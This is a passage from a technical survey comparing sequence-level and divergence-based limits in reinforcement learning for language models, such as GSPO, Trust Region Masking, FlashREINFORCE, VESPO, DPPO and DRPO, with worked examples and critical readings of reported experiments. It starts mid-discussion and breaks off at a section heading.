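$$\bar r_t=\text{sg}(\bar r)\,\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\text{sg}\bigl(\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\bigr)}$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient operator. The fraction always equals 1, so every token keeps the response's ratio, but the gradient flows through each token's own probability. Developers can then give each token its own advantage. If every token in a response has the same advantage, GSPO-token is identical to GSPO.

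### What the narrow range allows

Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's range at 0.9997 to 1.0004, several hundred times narrower than a typical token range. It has to be narrow because averaging over hundreds or thousands of tokens keeps the ratio very close to 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning for language models, warns that copying the usual 0.8 to 1.2 into GSPO clips almost nothing, so the trust region has almost no effect. Without length normalisation, the raw product of token ratios varies so widely that nearly every response falls outside the range and the gradient vanishes.

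Raising the two limits to the power of the response's length shows how much the probability of the whole response can change before GSPO removes it:

| Response length | Lower limit on the product | Upper limit on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 55 |

At 1,000 tokens, this is far stricter than the usual token clip. But the limit on the whole response loosens quickly with length because GSPO fixes the limit on the average change per token. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on GSPO and addresses its dependence on length.

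### The Qwen3 experiment

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They split each batch of responses into four mini-batches and made one update with each. GRPO's range, which they tuned for a fair comparison, was 0.8 to 1.27.

GSPO trained stably throughout. With the same computing power and number of questions, it reached higher training accuracy than GRPO and scored better on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and two programming benchmarks (LiveCodeBench and Codeforces). It also converged without routing replay, a technique GRPO needed, which makes the training software reuse the experts chosen during generation.

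GSPO achieved this while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and changing the clipping ranges did not remove this difference. Zheng and colleagues infer that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use the data inefficiently. A simpler explanation also fits the results: GSPO may do better because it constrains the policy more tightly. The experiment changed the importance weights, the unit of clipping and its strictness at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

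Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of limiting the whole response to how mixture-of-experts models behave. After one update to their 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts it activated for the same response were different, so the ratios of individual tokens fluctuated sharply. They argue that the likelihood of the whole response changes much less, because the model remains a competent language model whichever experts it uses.

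Averaging does dampen these fluctuations, but GSPO can still be sensitive to a single token because its range is so narrow. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the condition. If some tokens' log-ratios change by amounts δ<sub>t</sub>, the response's ratio is multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\delta_t\right)$$

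A token might have a probability of 0.4 in the generation software but 0.01 in the training software, a discrepancy like those in the training of LongCat-Next. Its log-ratio is then −3.7. In a response of 1,000 tokens whose other probabilities did not change, this one token lowers the geometric mean of the ratios to 0.9963, well below GSPO's lower limit. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the mean would be 0.99963, still just below the limit. If the advantage is negative, GSPO then discards the whole response.

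Developers normally recalculate the old policy's probabilities in the training software. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could also make this step unnecessary, because response likelihoods tolerate differences in precision. They offer this as an intuition and report no experiment. It is plausible when the discrepancies are small and scattered, but a few large ones could determine which responses GSPO clips.

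### Removing the weight and keeping the clip

Yao and colleagues tested whether GSPO's importance weight contributes to its success. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, updating the rollout policy every eight steps, with a clipping range of 0.9994 to 1.0008. One run multiplied each response's gradient by its importance weight, as GSPO does, and the other omitted the weight but kept the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

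This result is unsurprising because the range is so narrow that the weight changes the gradient by less than 0.1% for any response with a ratio inside it. Yao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model and one dataset, but the same arithmetic applies to any run with a range this narrow.

The result weakens the importance-sampling argument for GSPO, because a weight that hardly ever differs from 1 cannot correct much, even if it applies to the same unit as the reward. GSPO is close to a plain policy gradient with a clip that excludes some responses, so the case for limiting whole responses depends on the clip. GSPO's advantage over GRPO must come from the clip, from giving all the tokens in a response equal weight, or from both.

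### Rejecting responses

GSPO's clip, like PPO's, keeps the gradient of a failed response that has become more probable, even when the increase comes from a numerical discrepancy rather than earlier updates.

Response rejection, also called sequence masking, removes a response that has moved too far, regardless of its advantage. Liu, Li and Fu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, developed it to handle the training-inference mismatch. Their original rule tests the product of the token ratios. The developers of veRL, a widely used training package, later added a version that tests the geometric mean.

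The alternative is to keep every response and weight it by the exact product of its token ratios. Li and Liu (2025) calculate that its variance can grow in proportion to (1 + χ²)<sup>T</sup>, where T is the number of tokens and χ² is the largest amount by which the average squared ratio at a token exceeds 1. For 4,096 tokens, a χ² of 0.001 gives a factor of 60, and a χ² of 0.01 gives about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. They recommend capping the response weight, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

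They also expect token-level methods to suffice when policy updates are the only source of drift, because clipping can then keep the bias of token weights tolerable. In their analysis, the bias becomes intolerable when the mismatch is large and has several sources, such as changes in expert routing and differences between software packages.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues developed the most theoretical version of response rejection, Trust Region Masking. Its main criterion keeps a response only if the KL divergence stays below a threshold δ at every prefix:

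$$\max_t\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\leq\delta$$

The method computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, using the generation software's outputs stored with each response. This avoids an extra run of the model, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 4,096 tokens requires storing about 600 million numbers. When that is impractical, Li and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone, using half the squared log-ratio, which grows as the token's probability moves further in either direction.

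Some methods reject the whole response because removing one token's gradient does not change how far the updated policy diverges from the policy that generated the response, given the same prefix. Every later prefix in the response still contains that token, so the remaining gradients come from text that the updated policy might have been unlikely to produce.

Every error bound that Li and colleagues derive depends on the maximum divergence. Limiting the average divergence over the response would be simpler, but the average can stay tiny even when the policy changes greatly at one prefix.

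The bounds improve on the classical theory by limiting more tightly how far the distribution of prefixes can shift. The best one uses the fact that the prefixes cannot differ by more than the complete responses do. If *D*<sup>seq</sup> is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, and *D*<sup>max</sup> is the largest total variation distance at any prefix, the error is at most

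$$4\,T\,D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\,D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{seq}}$$

The following table gives the main bounds for a response of 4,096 tokens. All assume a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 at each prefix, and those that use the divergence over the whole response assume it is 0.01. The bounds in the last column also assume total variation distances of at most 0.005 at a prefix and 0.05 over the response.

| How the bound limits the shift in prefixes | From KL only | With total variation as well |
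|---|---|---|
| Adds the change at every earlier token (classical) | 1,677 | 839 |
| Does the same but caps the shift at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Applies Pinsker's inequality to the accumulated KL | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Uses the distance between complete responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Within either column, the improvement is about 205-fold. Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement by comparing 1,677 with 4.1, but those two numbers rest on different assumptions.

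### Does the guarantee apply?

Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward can change by at most 1. A possible error of 4.1 still exceeds that, and the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to guarantee any improvement. Li and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but it is vacuous at the values they use to illustrate it. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim more modestly that the method reduces the vacuity of the traditional bounds.

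Smaller policy changes would make the bound informative. The bound depends on the product of two distances, so it would fall below 1 if each were slightly less than half its assumed value. To confirm a gain of 0.01 from one update, both distances would have to be about a twentieth of their assumed values.

The theorem also requires the maximum divergence to stay below δ at every prefix that the rollout policy could reach, including those absent from the batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no response can exceed the threshold under this condition, so the mask removes responses only when the condition fails and the bound no longer applies. Rejecting the bad responses in a batch does not change how the policies behave on similar text outside it.

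They therefore use masking for two other purposes. It removes responses that would add large errors to the gradient, and it provides an acceptance rate to use as a diagnostic. They recommend keeping this rate above 70%, which is far too lenient as a test of the theorem's condition, since a single rejected response shows that the condition fails at the masking threshold.

A second theorem doesn't require the condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate and the distance between complete responses from the guaranteed improvement. If 5% of responses were rejected, the surrogate would need to predict a gain of more than 0.05 for the theorem to guarantee any improvement, even before counting the other error terms.

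The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using different software for generation and training, and measured accuracy on AIME 2025. Adding PPO's clip to token-level importance sampling widened the gap between the generation and training probabilities and lowered the score. Masking responses with a maximum divergence above 0.05 kept the gap bounded while accuracy improved, and so did masking those with an average divergence above 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. Li and colleagues explain that limiting the maximum catches isolated outliers, while limiting the average restricts small changes that accumulate.

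The successful threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the table. Even if the divergence over the whole response remained at 0.01, the best bound from KL alone would be about 183. The mask evidently helped in a regime where the theory provides no guarantee. The average criterion also worked on its own, although it cannot control the maximum that the theory depends on. Since the experiments cover one model and one benchmark, they support rejection as a practical safeguard against mismatch more than they support any particular criterion.

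### DeepSeek's one-sided mask

DeepSeek adopted a milder form of rejection for a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes adding a response mask to GRPO while keeping the token clip. The mask removes a response only if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}>\delta$$

The numerator comes directly from the generation software, so the test covers both outdated weights and numerical mismatch. DeepSeek describes the left side as a KL divergence, but for one response it is a rough estimate of that divergence, equal to minus the logarithm of the geometric mean ratio. The mask therefore removes failed responses that have already become less probable, as GSPO's lower limit does. A δ of 0.0003 would match GSPO's limit almost exactly, but DeepSeek does not publish its threshold.

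DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it has become unlikely to make can mislead or destabilise training. The mask keeps successful responses in the batch however much their probability has changed, though the token clip still applies to them. DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but gives no measurements. It also used routing replay and other corrections for mismatch, so the full system's success does not show how much the mask contributed.

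### FlashREINFORCE's mean-divergence gate

NVIDIA's *FlashREINFORCE*, published in November 2026, reports longer experiments. The method generates one response per prompt and trains on it asynchronously, typically four to eight updates later. In earlier runs, the researchers rejected responses whose geometric mean ratio fell outside 0.999 to 1.001. This removed up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

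GSPO's range is even narrower, but it worked for Zheng and colleagues. A likely reason is that their data were at most a few updates old and GSPO clips in only one direction for each sign of the advantage. NVIDIA's data were older, and its ratios included the numerical mismatch. Evidently, a threshold on the geometric mean that suits one system can discard too much data in another.

The replacement measures the change in each sampled token's probability, treating all the other tokens in the vocabulary as a single alternative. If the probability was *p<sub>t</sub>* at generation and is now *q<sub>t</sub>*, the measure is

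$$d_t=p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}$$

The method averages *d<sub>t</sub>* over the response and drops the response if the average exceeds a threshold. Unlike log-ratios, these values are never negative, so increases and decreases in token probability cannot cancel out. Suppose every token started with a probability of 0.4, which then doubled for half the tokens and halved for the rest. The geometric mean ratio is exactly 1, so by GSPO's measure the response has not changed. The average of *d<sub>t</sub>* is about 0.24, almost five times the recommended default threshold of 0.05.

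The measure is a lower bound on the full KL divergence. It does not change when probability moves among tokens that the model did not sample, so a response may pass the test even if the policy has changed substantially.

In one direct comparison, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same measure and threshold of 0.001, applied either to the average over a response or to each token separately. Training with response rejection remained stable for 2,160 updates and ended with 53.1% accuracy on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition. With token masking, accuracy peaked at 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237, while the training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01.

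This is the most direct evidence here for constraining the whole response, but the same threshold is stricter when applied to individual tokens. A token can easily exceed 0.001 in a response whose average is far lower, so the token mask may have removed many more gradients. The mask also acted in both directions, removing even gradients that would have brought a token's probability back towards its old value. PPO's clip keeps those gradients. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with two-directional token masks learned quickly at first but tended to collapse later, while training with one-directional masks stayed stable. The NVIDIA result is therefore evidence against a two-directional token mask, but much weaker evidence against PPO's clip.

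Another experiment removed the gate and kept the token weights. Neither run without the gate collapsed, but both eventually scored lower than the runs with it. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was almost the same with and without the gate for about 4,000 updates. The run without it then levelled off, reaching 30.6% near update 5,900, compared with 33.7% with the gate. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with data eight updates old, the run without a gate scored 64.0% after 1,000 updates and the run with a gate threshold of 0.01 scored 66.5%.

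The gate can help even when it rejects very few responses. In a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a threshold of 0.003, it removed 0.13% of them. The contrast with GSPO's heavy clipping suggests that response-level limits can work either by excluding rare damaged responses or by restraining the policy at every update.

### Soft weights for whole responses

Clipping and rejection both make an all-or-nothing decision, so a response just inside the limit counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, replaced the boundary with a weight that declines smoothly. Their method uses the exact product of the token ratios, *W*, without dividing by length:

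$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}\,e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

They derived this form by looking for a distribution over responses that stays close to the rollout policy but favours responses the updated policy makes more likely, while keeping the average ratio below a limit. A response whose probability has not changed has a weight of 1. With their settings, no weight can exceed about 1.24, however large the response's ratio, which prevents the exploding variance of exact importance weights.

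The settings depend on the advantage. For successful responses, *c*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *c*<sub>2</sub> is 3, so a response that has become twice as probable has a weight of 0.20. For failed responses the values are swapped, so a response that has become half as probable has a weight of 0.34. Like DeepSeek's mask, this limits how strongly training lowers the probability of failed responses that have already become less probable.

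Shen and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, GSPO and SAPO, which applies a soft weight to each token. They split each batch into eight mini-batches and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |

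VESPO's large lead on the mixture-of-experts model is consistent with the claim that response-level methods handle changes in routing better. In these tests, run by a different company from the one that developed GSPO, GSPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, at most 2.1 percentage points. Shen and colleagues used the published settings for the competing methods and reported each method's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, so the table compares peak accuracy and does not show which runs stayed stable.

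GSPO's constraint loosens as responses get longer. Using the exact product of the token ratios avoids this, but the constraint then tightens with length. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, a successful response of 100 tokens has a product of 1.11 and a weight of 0.89. One of 1,000 tokens has a product of 2.72 and a weight of 0.04, so it contributes almost nothing.

Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, combine the two units. They first pass each token's ratio through a function that flattens extreme values, then take the geometric mean of the results as the response's weight. In the gradient, each token also has a weight of its own:

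$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{\log r_t}{\tau}\right)^2}$$

The temperature τ sets how quickly the weight falls. A token whose log-ratio has magnitude τ contributes half as much as an unchanged one. An isolated outlier therefore loses influence without reducing the influence of the rest of the response. Glazyrina and colleagues report better stability and accuracy in mathematics and programming, but their main experiments limited responses to 512 tokens, a length at which the problems of long responses are mild.

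### The three examples under response-level limits

With the range from the Qwen3 experiment, GSPO removes Example 1, where the geometric mean of 1.01 is far above the upper limit of 1.0004. It also removes Example 2, where one rare token raised the mean to 1.0046, so the 999 tokens that did not change lose their gradients too. It keeps Example 3, where a token's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.80, because the mean of 0.9998 is just above the lower limit of 0.9997.

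Other response-level methods give different results. The table assumes that the tokens in Example 1 started at a probability of 0.5 and that the unsampled tokens kept their relative probabilities.

| Method | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | removes | removes | keeps |
| Trust Region Masking (maximum KL of 0.05) | keeps | keeps | removes |
| FlashREINFORCE (average of 0.001) | keeps | keeps | keeps |
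| VESPO | weight near 0 | weight near 0 | weight of 0.77 |

Trust Region Masking makes the opposite decision from GSPO in every case, although both methods use the whole response as the unit. The divergence at the changed token is about 0.009 in Example 2 and 0.18 in Example 3, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 in Example 3 counts as a much larger change under a test based on the next-token distribution.

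Whether GSPO keeps or removes an example also depends on how much unchanged text surrounds the token. It would keep Example 2 if the response were longer than about 11,500 tokens, and remove Example 3 if the response were shorter than about 710.

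## The case for limiting the change in the next-token distribution

Ratio clipping and GSPO measure an update using only the tokens that the model happened to generate. The trust-region theorem instead limits the distance between the old and new distributions over all possible next tokens. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is designed to follow the theorem more closely. Like PPO, it keeps or removes the gradient of each token separately, but it tests an estimate of that distance instead of the ratio. Trust Region Masking uses a similar test to reject whole responses, whereas DPPO removes only the gradient of the token where the distribution moved too far.

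### The ratio as a one-sample estimate

The argument of Qi and colleagues rests on the link, mentioned earlier, between the ratio and the total variation distance:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\left|\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}-1\right|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v\mu(v)\left|\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}-1\right|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v|\pi(v)-\mu(v)|=D_{\text{TV}}$$

At a given prefix, the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions is half the average of |*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, where *r<sub>t</sub>* is a token's new probability divided by its old one. This holds because the chance of drawing each token cancels the denominator of its ratio. A single sampled token therefore gives half of |*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1| as an estimate of the distance, and PPO's clip in effect limits that estimate. If the estimate were exact, an ε of 0.2 would limit the distance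 to 0.1.

Example 2 shows how inexact this estimate can be. One token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and if the other tokens lose probability in proportion, the total variation distance is 0.0099. In 9,999 draws out of 10,000, the model generates one of the other tokens, so the ratio is 0.99 and the estimate is about 0.005. In the remaining draw, the ratio is 100 and the estimate is 49.5, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. PPO's clip would keep the gradient in the 9,999 draws and remove it in the remaining one, even though the change in the policy is the same.

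### Rare and common tokens

A ratio clip lets a token's probability move by a fixed fraction of its starting value. The simplest version of DPPO lets it move by a fixed amount δ, which is the same as giving each token its own ratio limit:

$$|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|\leq\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad|r_t-1|\leq\frac{\delta}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

With a δ of 0.15, the two rules allow the following ranges:

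| Starting probability | Ratio clip of 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.1501 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

DPPO keeps the token in Example 2 because a probability of 0.01 is well within the range it allows. It masks the token in Example 3, even though ratio clipping allows that token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Qi and colleagues conclude that ratio clipping restrains rare tokens too much, which slows learning, and common tokens too little, which risks instability.

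Ratio clipping can also remove a rare token's gradient when no update has changed its probability, because generation and training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights. When Qi and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the ratios of low-probability tokens varied widely, while the total variation distances stayed much steadier.

Whether DPPO is stricter than the clip for common tokens depends on the threshold. At 0.15, it is stricter only for tokens that start above 0.75. Qi and colleagues used 0.2 in most of their large runs with total variation. At that threshold, DPPO never stops a falling token earlier than a clip at 0.8 would, and it would keep Example 3, where the change is 0.19. They also found similar performance at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so stricter treatment of common tokens probably contributed little to the total-variation version's success.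 The version that uses KL divergence is stricter. At its usual threshold of 0.05, it stops a token that starts at 0.99 from falling much below 0.92.

### The mask

DPPO maximises the sum of *M<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>* over the tokens, with the mask

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(r_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *D<sub>t</sub>* is the divergence between the two next-token distributions. The condition on *A<sub>t</sub>*(*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1) makes the mask one-sided, like PPO's clip, so DPPO keeps gradients that would move a token's probability back toward its old value, however large the divergence. Replacing *D<sub>t</sub>* with |*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1| gives PPO.

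The ratio still weights each gradient that the mask keeps, so the rare token in Example 2 would count a hundred times as much as a token whose probability had not changed. Qi and colleagues allowed such weights in their small stability experiments but capped them at 5 in the large runs. However, a cap of 3 made two less stable methods collapse sooner in the small experiments. They suspect that the cap weakened the learning signal from rare tokens.

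### Estimating the divergence

Comparing the full distributions takes too much memory, so DPPO merges tokens into categories before measuring the distance. The binary approximation, which FlashREINFORCE's gate also uses, has one category for the generated token and one for all other tokens. The top-K approximation keeps the K tokens that were most probable under the rollout policy, adds the generated token if it is not among them, and merges the rest.

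Suppose the model generated the word "so" at a prefix where the probabilities changed as follows:

| Next token | Rollout policy | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| "thus" | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| "hence" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The binary total variation distance is the change in the generated token, |0.50 − 0.52| = 0.02. The binary KL divergence is

$$0.50\log\frac{0.50}{0.52}+0.50\log\frac{0.50}{0.48}\approx0.0008$$

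With K = 3, the total variation distance is (0.02 + 0.22 + 0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.22, and the KL divergence is about 0.27. At a total variation threshold of 0.15, the change is negligible under the binary version but too large under the top-K version.

Merging tokens can only reduce the measured divergence, so both approximations are lower bounds on the true value, but top-K underestimates it only slightly. In one run that Qi and colleagues tracked, the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. For a response of 4,096 tokens, top-K with K = 20 stores about 82,000 probabilities, compared with about 600 million for the full vocabulary. Qi and colleagues chose 20 because their generation software returns at most 20 probabilities per position.

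The binary version only partly resolves the objection about single samples, because its result still depends on which token is drawn. If the model had generated "thus" instead of "so", the binary distance would have been 0.22 instead of 0.02. It is also biased. If the probabilities of the other tokens did not change, it averages about 0.10 over all possible draws in this example, less than half the true distance, whereas the ratio-based estimate averages to the true distance. But the binary distance can never exceed 1, so a rare token cannot produce an estimate like 49.5.

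The binary versions seem to be enough in practice. Qi and colleagues found that binary and top-20 versions performed about equally well on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The training package verl includes only the binary versions, for simplicity, according to its *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026).

### Predicting whether an update increases the divergence

Even with top-K, DPPO uses the generated token's ratio to decide whether an update would move the policy further away. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, show that this can give the wrong answer. A gradient step that raises one token lowers the others, and the divergence may shrink if the tokens that fall had previously gained too much. If *k* is the generated token, a small step that raises it changes the KL divergence at the rate

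$$\dot D=\bigl(\pi(k)-\mu(k)\bigr)-\sum_v\pi(v)\bigl(\pi(v)-\mu(v)\bigr)$$

The term before the sum has the same sign as *r<sub>t</sub>* − 1, so DPPO's test in effect ignores the sum. In the example above, "so" has gained 0.02 and its ratio is 1.04. If its advantage is positive, DPPO with top-K classifies the update as moving the distributions further apart and masks it. But the sum is about 0.053, so the rate is 0.02 − 0.053 = −0.033 and the update would bring the distributions closer together. About three quarters of the probability that "so" would gain from this update comes from "hence", whose probability had tripled.

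Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction on 61 fresh batches of 1,024 responses. An average batch had 1,435 tokens beyond the threshold, and the two direction tests disagreed on only about 82 of them. The divergence then increased for 36.9% of the disputed tokens that the ratio test kept and 34.2% of those that the prediction test kept. The prediction test had the lower rate in 38 of the 61 batches. The gain is small, partly because the gradients of all the other tokens also affect the divergence. The two tests always agree under the binary approximation, so the correction matters only to developers who use the top-K approximation.

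### The updates that caused a collapse

To find out which updates make training unstable, Qi and colleagues started with an algorithm that collapsed and looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model was known to be able to solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% training accuracy. In each round, the model generated eight responses to each of 64 questions, and they made four updates. They used a low-precision number format, BFloat16, to expose numerical problems.

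The unstable algorithm weighted each token by its ratio and had no limit. Qi and colleagues added a mask that removed a token's gradient only when

$$A_t<0\quad\text{and}\quad\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\geq0.5$$

This mask dropped an update only if the response had failed and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. That was enough to stabilise training, although the mask never removed more than 0.5% of updates. Training still collapsed with a threshold of 0.8. It also collapsed with a threshold of 0.5 when the researchers recalculated the old probabilities in the training software, which suggests that numerical mismatch caused many of the harmful cases.

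Qi and colleagues also observed that rewards became more erratic as the share of these updates rose. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the updates cause the failure, since a model that is already failing may produce large changes in probability. The success of the mask is better evidence. Qi and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of a likely token can damage what the model learned before.

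The experiment supports only half of their criticism of PPO. It shows that, in this setting, training stayed stable despite many updates that a clip would have removed, but it does not show that the clip lets dangerous changes through. A token can lose 0.5 in probability only if it started at 0.5 or more, so its ratio is at most 0.5. A clip with a lower limit of 0.8 would therefore have removed all the same updates, provided that it used the generation software's probabilities. Training also stayed stable with updates like the one in Example 3, where the token lost only 0.19.

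### Removing the clip for rare tokens

A second experiment tested whether those extra restrictions slow learning. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's mathematics problems, using GRPO with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28. When they stopped clipping tokens whose probability at generation was below 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster than with the ordinary clip. The tokens that the ordinary clip removed mostly had probabilities below 0.15, and they often occurred where the model was uncertain about the next token.

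Qi and colleagues also removed each limit separately for tokens below 0.1:

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Training reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper only | little faster than the ordinary clip | stayed high |
| Lower only | much faster at first, then fell | collapsed |
| Both | fast and stable | did not collapse |

The collapse after removing only the lower limit is consistent with DAPO's decision to keep that limit unchanged. But the lower limit affected the speed of learning more than the upper limit did, and removing both sped up learning without causing a collapse. This may be because the probabilities of rare tokens could then rise in successful responses as easily as they fell in failed ones. DPPO also gives rare tokens more room, since a token whose probability starts below 0.15 can fall to zero without reaching a threshold of 0.15. However, the experiment did not use a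 divergence test, so it supports giving rare tokens more room in both directions but does not show which rule should do so.

Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often at step 50 of a run on Qwen3-4B-Base. The lists for successful and failed responses include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider important for reasoning. They also include "the" and other very common tokens. The lists don't account for how often each token occurs, so they can't show that GRPO clips reasoning tokens at a higher rate than other tokens.

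### Replacing the mask with a smooth penalty

DPPO's mask is still all-or-nothing, and it does nothing to bring back a token that has already moved too far. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, address both problems with a method called DRPO, which replaces the mask with a penalty. For one token it maximises

$$r_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t\mid s_t)\,(r_t-1)^2$$

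Taking the gradient shows that the penalty multiplies the token's usual contribution by

$$w_t=1-\text{sign}\bigl(A_t(r_t-1)\bigr)\,\frac{|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

When an update moves a token's probability away from its old value, the weight falls steadily as the change grows and reaches zero when the change equals δ. Beyond δ the weight is negative, so the gradient pushes the probability back. With a δ of 0.15, the token in Example 3 would have a weight of −0.27, and the one in Example 2 a weight of 0.93. An update that moves the probability back towards its old value has a weight above 1.

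The factor |*A<sub>t</sub>*| keeps the boundary in the same place for every token. Without it, the weight would reach zero at a change of δ|*A<sub>t</sub>*|, so a token with an advantage of 1.7 could move almost three times as far as one with an advantage of −0.6. In both settings where Yao, Zhou and colleagues removed the factor, performance fell and training became unstable.

They also show that penalising a standard divergence does not produce the same boundary. Training calculates the penalty from the generated token alone, and what matters is the weight that this puts on the gradient:

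| Penalty | Weight on an update that moves the token away | Where the weight reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, an earlier method with a squared ratio penalty | 1 − \|*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1\|/ε | at a fixed ratio |
| KL divergence | 1 + sign(*A<sub>t</sub>*)/(2δ*r<sub>t</sub>*) | at a fixed ratio for negative advantages, never for positive ones |
| Total variation distance | 1 − 1/(2δ) | at no particular distance, because the weight is constant |
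| DRPO | 1 − \|π − μ\|/δ | at a fixed change in probability |

SPO's weight has no lower limit. With an ε of 0.2, the rare token in Example 2 would have a weight of −494. Such cases are common enough to matter, because 7.8% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base generated had a probability of 0.01 or less.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, SPO, DPPO and training without a limit in six settings. The settings used four models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and included two low-precision versions of the training on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. On AIME 2024 and 2025, DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method in all six settings. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision. Training without a limit sometimes did well, but in three settings the model's accuracy dropped during training. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it fell from 25% to 17%.

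Tuning DPPO's threshold brought its scores closer to DRPO's. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base at normal precision, DPPO still scored below DRPO at its best threshold, 0.15. With low precision throughout, it matched DRPO at a threshold of 0.6. DRPO used the same setting everywhere, so part of its advantage is that it needs less tuning.

The reason for DRPO's success is less clear. Applying the penalty only to tokens beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well as applying it everywhere, so Yao, Zhou and colleagues credit the push back towards the old policy. Yet they report using a δ of 12.5. With that value, their formula would keep every weight between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reverse a gradient, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. DRPO would then be almost the same as training without a limit, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in results. The 12.5 may be a coefficient that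 the code defines differently from δ.

Several researchers worked on more than one of these methods, and Qi and Zhou co-wrote the papers on DPPO, DRPO and the predictive mask. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tests DPPO separately. DPPO's best scores on AIME 2024 were 33.96% at a policy lag of 1 and 32.71% at a lag of 8. Both were higher than GRPO's, and neither run collapsed later, but the competing method scored higher still.

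### Position and accumulated change

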